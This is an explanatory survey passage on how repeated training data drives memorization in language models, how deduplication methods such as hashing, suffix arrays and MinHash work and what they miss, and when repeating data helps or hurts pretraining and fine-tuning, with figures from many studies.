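In a small fine-tuning dataset, the same number of copies makes up a far larger share than in pretraining. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, varied the number of copies over six levels. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with the text that preceded it, to 75,000 ordinary training examples. Each one appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave the fine-tuned models the preceding text and counted how often the right address or number appeared in the output:

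| Copies | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Training lasted three epochs, so the models saw each item three times as often as the first column shows, and 10 copies meant 30 exposures. Those 10 copies made up about one in every 8,300 examples, whereas 16 copies of a passage in Hubble's smaller dataset appeared in about one in every 3 million training sequences.

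Each level used different items, so some groups could have been easier to memorize for other reasons. To check this, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 items at five of the levels. The extraction rate was 0% with one copy, 36% with 5, 90% with 10 and 98% with 50, so the extra copies caused most of the rise.

The differences between the four models are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the training settings. In the runs shown in the table, every model used the same learning rate and number of epochs. In other runs, Noor and colleagues chose the settings for each model separately, based on how well it performed its ordinary tasks. VaultGemma then reproduced 95.8% of the 10-copy items, up from 0%, and Gemma-3 reproduced 93.6%, up from 1.1%. Gemma-3 also reproduced about 30% of the single-copy items, though this figure varied widely between runs. VaultGemma's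 developers had used differential privacy in pretraining, but this does not protect data added later.

Applying differential privacy during fine-tuning was much more effective. Noor and colleagues found no successful extraction in 9,600 attempts, even with 50 copies. But some models performed considerably worse. Llama's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%.

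Loss was a poor predictor of which items a model would reproduce. Across the runs without differential privacy, when an item the model reproduced was compared with one it did not, the reproduced item scored higher on a loss-based measure of memorization only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Loss can therefore show that repetition has affected a group of passages, but it does not reliably identify which of them the model will reproduce.

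### Why passages with equal numbers of copies differ

A model can repeat some passages after seeing few copies because it can largely work them out. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how models change during training, concludes that verbatim memorization requires substantial repetition. It attributes many apparent cases of memorization from a single copy to templates or frequent patterns learned elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues likewise found that the rare passages their largest model could recite tended to be easy to complete. The model also failed to recite some passages with thousands of copies, often because it got an unimportant character wrong.

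Predictability can also prevent memorization. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails, some of which were paired with a four-digit code that the correct reply always included. In one version of the data, the code was also visible in the original email, and the models learned to copy it. They could not recall the code when it was missing from the email, even after extensive repetition in training. When the code was blanked out of the training emails, the models had to learn which code belonged to which email, and recall could become reliable.

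The loss function explains the difference. A training example raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the code is visible and the model has learned to copy it, p might be 0.99, so the push is 0.01. If the model has to guess a digit, p is about 0.1 and the push is 0.9. Further copies of an email with a visible code therefore change the model very little. This applies most clearly to fine-tuning like this, where the loss covers only the reply. In pretraining, the loss covers the whole text, so the model also has to predict a code the first time it appears in a document.

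It is less clear how memorization is affected by redundancy, meaning how much of a text a reader could reconstruct from the rest. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined about 10,000 sequences from the training data of Pythia, a family of openly available models. They report that about 79% of memorized sequences had low redundancy, which would suggest that models more readily memorize dense, unpredictable text. But their formula, as printed, gives higher values to more varied text, which is the opposite of redundancy. Their reported averages, above 4, are also impossible for a measure that should lie between 0 and 1, though they would fit an unscaled measure of variety. If that is what the figures represent, the memorized sequences were mostly the repetitive ones, in line with T5's blank space. They also find that additional copies hardly affected sequences that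 were already memorized, but these sequences had scores close to the maximum, with little room to rise.

When passages had equal numbers of copies in Hubble, the 1B models showed no noticeable difference in memorization between popular and unpopular books, and the 8B models showed only a slight one. Wei and colleagues had expected models to memorize passages from popular books more easily, since other web pages are more likely to discuss those books.

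Other repeated items in the dataset can matter more. Schwarzschild and colleagues inserted codes with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 copies into the same fine-tuning data, and the model ranked even the two-copy codes well above most of the 10,000 possible codes. When every code had two copies, the ranking fell to chance. The mixed data contained more inserted emails, so the frequent codes may have taught the model to associate emails with codes in general, which would make the rare ones easier to learn. Noor and colleagues also mixed their six copy counts in one dataset, and their extraction rates at low counts might have been lower without the 50-copy items. Wei and colleagues saw little such interference in pretraining. Models trained with only the book passages and paraphrases, only the personal data or only the test questions gave much the same results as a model trained with all of them. But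 that check compared averages across broad types of text, so it would not have detected an effect of some biographies on others.

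## How does deduplication work, and what does it miss?

Extra copies make a passage easier to extract, so removing them should reduce memorization, and experiments confirm this. Finding the copies is difficult because a collection of 360 million web pages contains about 65 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. Curators therefore use faster methods, each of which defines a copy differently and misses duplicates that don't fit its definition.

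### Finding the copies

The simplest method is hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts get the same number, and different texts almost always get different ones. A program reads through the collection once, records each text's number, and drops any text whose number is already recorded. This method was applied to every paragraph in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and to the first 100 characters of each article in RealNews, a news collection.

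Changing a single character in a text changes its hash. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) give the example of two copies of a news report that differ only in their openings, "MINEOLA, N.Y." and "(AP)". Neither kind of hashing would match these openings. Lee and colleagues therefore developed two more thorough methods, one for finding repeated passages and one for finding similar documents.

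To find repeated passages, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long sequence and built a suffix array, which is an alphabetical list of every ending of that sequence. For the word "banana", the list is *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. If a string occurs twice, two endings start with it, and sorting brings them together. Here the neighbors *ana* and *anana* both start with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in "banana". A program can find every repeated string by comparing each entry with the next, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. When two documents shared at least 50 consecutive tokens, they deleted the shared passage from one of them. A copy that differs from the original at least once in every 50 tokens escapes this method.

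To find similar documents, they used MinHash, which works in four steps:

1. Represent each document as the set of its overlapping five-word runs. The similarity S of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two combined.
2. Hash every run and keep only the smallest number for each document. Any run in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest hash, so the two documents get the same number with probability S.
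3. Repeat this with many hash functions, which gives each document a list of numbers.
4. Divide the list into r bands of b numbers each. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band.

The last step is called locality-sensitive hashing. It saves the program from comparing all pairs, because documents that agree on a band end up in the same group. The chance of agreeing on one whole band is S^b, and the chance of failing to agree on any of the r bands is (1 − S^b)^r, so

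probability of becoming a candidate pair = 1 − (1 − S^b)^r

The choice of b and r determines how sharply the method separates similar documents from dissimilar ones. Lee and colleagues used the settings in the last column:

| Similarity S | b = 13, r = 20 (260 hashes) | b = 20, r = 450 (9,000 hashes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

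With 260 hashes per document, a curator would miss about a third of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. Using 9,000 hashes catches nearly all of them but takes much more computation. Lee and colleagues then checked each candidate pair with a slower comparison based on the number of edits needed to turn one document into the other.

MinHash compares whole documents, so its results depend on their length. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word article alters five of its nearly 500 five-word runs, and the similarity stays at 0.98. But if two 1,000-word articles share only a 100-word quotation, their similarity is just 0.05. MinHash will not find the quotation, but a suffix array will.

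Short texts can escape both methods. Suppose a second website copies Odile Varnham's 31-word biography but changes "Hull" and "York" to other towns. The two changes alter 10 of the 27 runs, so the similarity falls to 0.46. Even with 9,000 hashes, the chance of a match is less than 1 in 10,000. The suffix array would miss this copy too, because the biography is shorter than 50 tokens.

### The first large test

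Lee and colleagues applied both methods to four collections:

| Collection | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in a repeated 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (360 million web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews (31 million news articles) | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark (30 million sentences) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| English Wikipedia (2.9 million pages) | 0.4% | 2.8% |

C4 and RealNews contained this much repetition even after their developers had deduplicated them. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times in C4. Many of the near-duplicates were computer-generated pages, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the cities and dates. The largest group of near-duplicates had 250,933 members. The One Billion Word Benchmark's figure of 0.8% is low mostly because its texts are short, with 90% having fewer than 50 tokens.

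They then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token string copied from the training data:

| Training data | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
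| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.14% | 0.17% |

After one epoch, deduplication had reduced copying by a factor of 10 to 14. After two, the factor was only 6 to 9, partly because the models trained on deduplicated data copied more after a second pass through it.

The two models trained on deduplicated data still copied some text. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document that had duplicates, the model trained on the original data closely matched the real continuation more than 40% of the time. The other two did so less often, but they still copied more when prompted from duplicated documents than from unique ones. Carlini and colleagues later tested the same three models and confirmed that the two trained on deduplicated data memorized less. They suggest that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies,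 since there are several valid definitions of a duplicate.

The effect of deduplication on held-out loss depends on the held-out text. Lee and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Deduplication made little difference to perplexity on C4 validation pages with no near-duplicates. On pages that had near-duplicates in the original training data, the models trained on deduplicated data had higher perplexity, which is consistent with the model trained on the original data having memorized those pages. On Wikipedia, removing repeated passages lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, although the model had trained on fewer tokens.

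In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), however, small models trained on 100 million tokens of C4 had a higher loss on the ordinary C4 validation set when their training data had been deduplicated further. Overlap between the training and validation sets may explain part of this, since 4.6% of C4's validation pages had near-duplicates in its training data. Lee and colleagues found that such overlap had a large effect in an earlier model, Transformer-XL. Its perplexity was 21.8 on its whole official validation set, 10.1 on the examples with near-duplicates in its training data, and 23.6 on the rest.

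Deduplication can also remove text that a model should learn. Lee and colleagues point out that a line crediting an author often appears in many documents, so deleting repeated passages might remove the credit and leave the content. They did not measure such harms. They also warn that deduplication does not make it safe to train on passwords or medical records, since one copy always remains.

### Altered copies

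The copies that deduplication misses would matter little if models memorized only exact repetitions. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested this by fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 books. Into each book they inserted ten versions of an invented 100-token passage, one of them the original and the other nine altered. They then measured how well the model's loss distinguished the original passages from similar ones it had never seen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

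| Versions inserted | Detection score |
|---|---|
| The original only, once | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |

Four changes per copy hardly reduced memorization, and four evenly spaced changes are enough to keep the copies from sharing any 50-token run. Someone who wanted a model to memorize a passage could use such copies to evade deduplication with a suffix array. Shilov and colleagues propose that authors use them to mark their work, so that they can later detect whether a developer trained on it.

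In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how many exact copies an altered copy is worth. They trained models on altered copies and others on one to ten exact copies, then found the number of exact copies that gave the same detection score as a set of altered ones. Across four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, an altered copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact one. With half of the tokens replaced, it was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. Altered copies contributed to extraction to a similar degree.

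The models could also connect fragments of a passage that were separated by other text. When one random token separated every 20-token piece, the copy was worth 0.83 of an exact one. When the pieces were scattered through the training data, they were worth only 0.48. Changing the word order did more damage than inserting tokens, and reversing the order of a tenth of the token pairs reduced a copy's value to about 0.53.

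Paraphrases contributed much less to memorization than copies with a few words changed. Shilov and colleagues had three language models rewrite the passages, and a paraphrase contributed 0.13, 0.21 or 0.34 as much as an exact copy, depending on which model wrote it. Paraphrases that shared more four-token runs with the original contributed more. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, which badly damages the meaning, contributed 0.43 as much as an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases. Memorization in these models therefore depended mostly on shared wording. The tests continued the training of existing small models, so larger models trained from scratch might differ.

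Altered copies are common in real training data. SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens, was made by deduplicating an earlier collection at the document level, which removed about half of it. It still contains more than 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 exact copies each. Shilov and colleagues searched 5% of SlimPajama for text similar to 100 sequences that each had about 1,000 exact copies, then scaled up the counts. They estimated that each sequence had, on average, about 4,000 additional copies that differed by at most 14 token edits. Their experiments suggest that each altered copy adds at least 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, so together the altered copies would contribute more than the 1,000 exact ones.

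Removing every copy that shared a 50-token run with the sequence would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of it and 6,000 within 30. These figures are for heavily repeated text, such as Wikipedia's templated articles on French communes. A typical passage has far fewer versions. A curator could lower the threshold to 20 tokens, but this would also delete useful text and leave gaps in the documents. Developers who remove test questions from training data face the same problem, because many of their filters also rely on exact matches of a fixed length.

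### Removing every exact copy

Deduplication keeps one copy of each passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, went further and removed every copy of the passages a model could reproduce. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, prompted the model with 25 of them, and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. They deleted these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

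The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted sequences, and the share was similar for all model sizes. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with stricter filters. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch of training data that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence, and the model trained after this filtering could still complete about 1% of the sequences.

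The surviving sequences had different causes:

- **Near-duplicates.** Exact filtering misses a copy with a changed word or punctuation mark. Liu and colleagues searched for text similar to a random selection of the surviving sequences, and found near-duplicates for every one.
- **Short overlaps.** The training data may contain pieces of a sequence that are too short for the filter to detect, and the model can put them together.
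- **Predictable text.** A model can continue a list of Roman numerals without having seen that particular list.

Liu and colleagues could not measure exactly how much each cause contributed, but they showed that the mix changed as the filter became stricter. Famous quotations gave way to counting and other patterns, and a growing share of the surviving sequences could also be completed by models trained on other data, including GPT-2 XL, an older model of similar size. The 40% therefore consists largely of copies that the filter missed, while much of the final 1% is ordinary generalization, which no filter could prevent without removing the pattern itself. They found no case of a model composing an original passage that happened to match a deleted one.

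The 40% is a share of the sequences the first model could complete, which are a small and unusual part of the training data. The continuations are also only 25 tokens long, so more of the completions are likely to be predictable text than with longer continuations.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-filtering experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. They removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences, and the new model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the memorized sequences in their data were software licenses and other boilerplate, which appear on the web in many versions with different years and names. This probably explains why the figure is higher than 40%.

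Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn a passage from altered copies alone. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of each of three recent texts, which were about 250 tokens long and which the models had almost certainly never seen. Even when random tokens replaced half of each version, a model with 500 million parameters learned to reproduce the original exactly. Randomly changing the case of letters also worked, because it changes how the text divides into tokens. Models mostly failed to learn the text from versions that contained only a short piece of it surrounded by random tokens. Larger models generally succeeded more often. This was a deliberate attack with far more copies than most texts have, but it shows that a model can learn a passage from a dataset that passes an exact-match check.

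### Texts that say the same thing

Some curators also remove semantic duplicates, such as a translation of a text they already have. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When two documents' embeddings are closer than some threshold, the curators drop one of the documents.

In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that semantic duplicates matter more as models improve. For each of 1,000 web documents, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that document would change the model's parameters. They compared it with the gradient for an altered version of the document, such as a French, German or Chinese translation. In weaker models, the translation's gradient was often no closer to the original's than an unrelated English document's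 was, because the gradient mostly reflected the language and other surface features. In stronger models, translations' gradients were consistently closer to the originals' than those of unrelated documents were.

If two documents change a model in the same way, the second adds less. Kazdan and colleagues express this with a formula for the effective number of documents:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

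Here n is the number of training documents, K is the number of different meanings they are drawn from, and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the gradients are for two documents with the same meaning. If 10 million documents are drawn from 10 million meanings, some meanings come up several times and others not at all. The effective number of documents is then about 9.1 million for a weak model with ρ = 0.1 and about 5.6 million for a strong model with ρ = 0.8, so the same dataset is effectively smaller for the stronger model.

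Larger models also train on larger datasets, which contain more near neighbors. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for 192 million documents from an already deduplicated collection. As samples grew to about a million documents, the average distance from a document to its nearest neighbor shrank at a steady, predictable rate, but it shrank much faster in samples of more than 10 million. In a collection of text written by language models, this acceleration began at about a tenth of that sample size, which suggests that such text is less varied.

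The evidence that semantic duplicates harm training is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognize them, so they used exact repeats as a substitute, in models with 34 to 344 million parameters. The harm from repeats grew with model size, but Kazdan and colleagues describe exact repeats as a worst case. A document can also be closer to the original than unrelated text is without being redundant. A translation, for example, may still teach a strong model a good deal that the original does not.

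These results are compatible with the finding by Shilov and colleagues that memorization depends on shared wording, because they concern different outcomes. A French translation of Varnham's biography may teach a strong model much of what the English one would, including her birthplace, but it contains few of the tokens the model would need to recite the English text. To prevent recitation, a curator should look first for copies with similar wording. Removing translations and paraphrases mainly avoids training on content the model already has, but it may also remove some of the exposures that would have taught the model a fact.

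## When does repeating training data help a model, and when does it hurt?

Repeating a passage makes a model more likely to recite it, but curators often repeat data on purpose because good text is scarce. A few more passes over the same data usually improve performance on new text more than stopping training would. Repetition is still worse than training for just as long on fresh text of the same quality, slightly at first and much more so later.

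In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) made both comparisons with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. In the second epoch, a repeated token lowered held-out loss as much as 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens did. Over eight epochs, a repeated token was worth an average of about 0.65 fresh tokens in the longest runs and zero or less in the shortest.

### Repeating a whole dataset

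A common rule of thumb, that four epochs cost little, comes from the 2023 paper *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models for it, repeating each dataset in full. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion. Further epochs helped less and less, and after about 16 there was little left to gain. The paper expresses this as an effective amount of data:

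D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. With a billion unique tokens, four epochs are worth about 3.7 billion fresh tokens, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 billion.

In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Yet loss rose partway through some of the paper's own runs, such as those with 44 epochs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their formula is

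loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

- **E** is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable.
- **A/N^α** is the cost of having a limited model, where N is the number of parameters.
- **B/(U(1 + R))^β** is the cost of limited training. U(1 + R) is the total number of training tokens, so this term gives repeated tokens full credit.
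- **P × R × N/U** is the penalty. It grows with every extra pass, and it is larger for big models and small datasets.

A, B, α, β, E and P are constants fitted to training runs. With the published values (P is about 0.023), the formula gives these losses for two models that share 200 million unique tokens:

| Epochs | Cost of limited training | Penalty, 125M model | Loss, 125M model | Penalty, 500M model | Loss, 500M model |
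|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 4.05 | 0 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.71 | 0.06 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 3.47 | 0.17 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 3.33 | 0.40 | 3.35 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.29 | 0.86 | 3.67 |

The larger model does best with 4 epochs, while the smaller one still improves slightly between 8 and 16. By epoch 8, the smaller model has the lower loss. The simple formula understates how quickly the harm builds up, because in the experiments each extra epoch did more damage than the one before. A version with four fitted constants in the penalty matches the runs more closely but gives the same best epoch counts in this example.

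Lovelace and colleagues tested the formulas by training the model that each one predicted would be best. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the 2023 formula favored 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. The four-constant formula favored 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, which gave 17.7. Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues attribute that advice to constants fitted to another group's experiments. When they refitted the 2023 formula to single-epoch runs from the paper that introduced it, it also favored larger models and fewer epochs.

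A stronger penalty on large parameters (weight decay) makes repetition less harmful. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. The higher setting also raised the loss of models that trained for only one epoch, so it is worthwhile only when a developer has a lot of compute relative to the available data.

### Model size and the best number of epochs

The formula's penalty depends on N/U, so a larger model needs fewer epochs only if its dataset does not grow with it. Chai and Xiong confirmed this with two sets of runs. When every model trained on the same one billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When each model had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed close to 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

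This also explains why training for four epochs did little harm in 2023. The 8.7-billion-parameter model had about 5 unique tokens per parameter and made three extra passes, so R × N/U was about 0.6. By Chai and Xiong's fit, that adds about 0.01 bits per byte of text to the loss. But the limit isn't always four epochs. In runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens became half as useful as fresh ones after four or five epochs. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

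The kind of text matters too, although studies disagree about how. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) puts the best number of repetitions at 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. Chai and Xiong, who trained on each source separately, found that code could be repeated less than prose before performance suffered. They suggest that performance deteriorates faster on predictable text, such as code, because it contains less information per token.

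Spacing out the repeats also helps. Chai and Xiong found that showing a model each chunk of data several times in a row gave a much higher loss than going through the whole dataset the same number of times.

### Replaying a small part of the data

Incomplete deduplication can also leave a dataset that is mostly unique text, with a small part that the model sees many times. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training data, and kept the other 90% unique. A model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as a model half its size. They suspected that the worst damage occurs when the repeated part is small enough to memorize but large enough that memorizing it uses much of the model's capacity.

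In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. Documents that appeared once always supplied 90% of the training tokens, and a separate pool of repeated documents supplied the other 10%. The researchers varied how many times they replayed the pool, making it smaller as replays increased so that the total amount of repeated text stayed the same.

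The largest model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and about 155 replays did it the most harm:

- total training tokens: 20 × 344 million = 6.88 billion
- tokens from repeated documents: 10% of 6.88 billion = 688 million
- size of the pool: 688 million / 155 ≈ 4.4 million

Replaying 69 million tokens 10 times or 230,000 tokens 3,000 times would fill the same share of training but do less damage. At the worst replay count, the model's held-out loss matched that of a model trained without repetition on 67% of the compute, so repeating a tenth of the data wasted a third of the compute. The loss was only about 3% higher, but loss falls so slowly with added compute that making up even a small increase takes a lot more of it.

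The number of repeats that did the most harm was lower for larger models. A model with 34 million parameters did worst when it repeated a pool of roughly 50,000 tokens about 1,400 times, where it lost 19% of its compute. Training for longer or shorter hardly changed the most harmful number of repeats.

The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. Chudnovsky and colleagues ran each setting once, many of the peaks were broad, and they converted loss to compute using a curve fitted to six runs. Their weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the value that Lovelace and colleagues treat as standard, may have made repetition more harmful. The share of repeated text probably matters too, since the far smaller share in the Hubble experiment did not lower benchmark scores.

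### Why the damage peaks

A lack of storage space probably doesn't explain the peak in these models. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 344 million parameters can store about 1.2 billion bits. The model needs about 4.2 bits to encode each token of text it has not memorized, so memorizing 4.4 million tokens would take roughly 19 million bits, less than 2% of its capacity. Ordinary training may use capacity less efficiently, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor for a lack of space to explain the peak.

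Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in linear regression, a much simpler method that predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. In their setup, the correct answer depends on many features, but the model is given only some of them, and the rest act like noise. This noise varies across fresh examples and tends to cancel out, but it is identical in every copy of an example.

If someone averages 100 independent, equally noisy measurements, the variance of the average is 1/100 of the variance of a single measurement. If only 90 are independent and the other 10 are copies of one measurement, the copies add 10² = 100 times a single measurement's variance to the sum, instead of 10 times. The variance of the average is then (90 + 100)/100² of a single measurement's variance, which is 1.9 times as much as with 100 independent measurements. The copied measurement gets ten times the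 weight of any other, although it carries no more information.

The same square appears in the formula for the expected error on new examples:

error = s × [1 + tr(M⁻¹(C_u + r²C_d)M⁻¹)], with M = C_u + rC_d

Here r is the number of copies, s measures how much the hidden features matter, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. C_u and C_d summarize the visible features of the unique and the repeated examples. Copies contribute to the fit (M) in proportion to r, but to the noise in proportion to r².

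This explains why more copies can hurt. The harm then declines because, with a fixed budget, more copies mean fewer distinct repeated examples. A handful of repeated examples can distort a fit with hundreds of visible features in only a few of the hundreds of possible ways, and once the fit matches those examples exactly, further copies change almost nothing. The harm is greatest in between, when there are enough repeated examples to distort much of the fit and enough copies of each to affect it substantially.

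Simulations agreed with the formula. The pool size at which learners did worst was larger for those that saw more features, as it was for larger language models. The regression shows that a peak can arise without anything specific to language models, but it does not establish that the same mechanism causes the peak in language models.

### Repeating good documents instead of adding worse ones

These comparisons assume that fresh text is as good as the text it would replace. A curator who has run out of the best documents has to choose between repeating them and adding worse ones. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They used RefinedWeb, a filtered web collection, and DCLM-baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb that a quality classifier scored highest. Ten epochs on DCLM-baseline gave better results than one epoch on RefinedWeb,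 provided they raised weight decay.

Repetition still had a cost, as the scores of a model with 12.6 billion parameters show. Each run used 252 billion tokens in total, and the score is a normalized average over 22 tasks:

| Epochs on DCLM-baseline | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Fresh good documents worked best, followed by repeated good documents, then fresh but worse ones. This order could change with more repetition. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, repeating the larger collection a couple of times would beat repeating the smaller one very many times.

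They also chose the number of copies for each document separately, in models with 7 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. When they could choose from 3.8 trillion tokens, nothing beat using one copy of each of the best documents, which scored 46.1 on the same 22 tasks (here out of 100). When they cut the pool to 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates, the best method used up to five copies of the top documents and fewer of lower-scoring ones. It scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for using each selected document about three times. The difference is small, but it suggests that repeating every document in a dataset the same number of times is a crude choice when the documents vary in quality.

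### Repetition in reasoning fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on long worked solutions can benefit from far more repetition than pretraining does. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gave each model 51,200 updates, one example at a time, and varied how many different examples those updates covered. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a test of graduate-level science:

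| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 12.4% |

The gains leveled off once a model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions, and the smaller model got worse after that. Part of the improvement came from models learning to finish their solutions, which they must do to give a final answer. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of attempts, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs.

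Held-out loss on other worked solutions rose with more epochs, so by the usual measure for pretraining, repetition harmed these models too, even though their answers improved. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the training brings out abilities the model already has instead of teaching new ones. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which fits this explanation. A few hundred examples may be enough to show a model how to set out its reasoning, while pretraining has to supply facts and patterns the model has not yet seen. Kopiczko and colleagues still regard the cause as an open question.

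More examples help if the model makes enough passes over them. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a model trained for eight epochs on 2,500 examples did better than one trained for a single epoch on 20,000, after the same number of updates. Eight epochs on all 20,000 did better still, though each update used eight times as many examples.

Repetition may also make what a model learns less durable. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained a model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Before this training, the model could solve 94.7% of the test problems when made to reason first, but without that requirement it reasoned first in only 39% of its answers. One version was trained on 579 solutions repeated about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions used once each. Both then reasoned first every time and solved about 95% of the problems.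 After further training on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics, the version trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other stayed at 94.8%.

A third version was trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time, and lost nothing. The fragility therefore came from repeating the texts, not from having few problems. Five updates of reasoning training reversed nearly all of the loss. These models learned through an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the model and used a new one to train on the everyday instructions, the version with repeated solutions was unharmed, although a harsher test still showed some weakness.

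Repeating data does not help fine-tuning in general. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that on ordinary tasks, extra passes over the data did not reliably improve performance and often weakened a model's ability to follow other instructions. One model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a customer support task, scored 0.73 on a test of instruction-following after two epochs but only 0.34 after eight.

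### From small models to large ones

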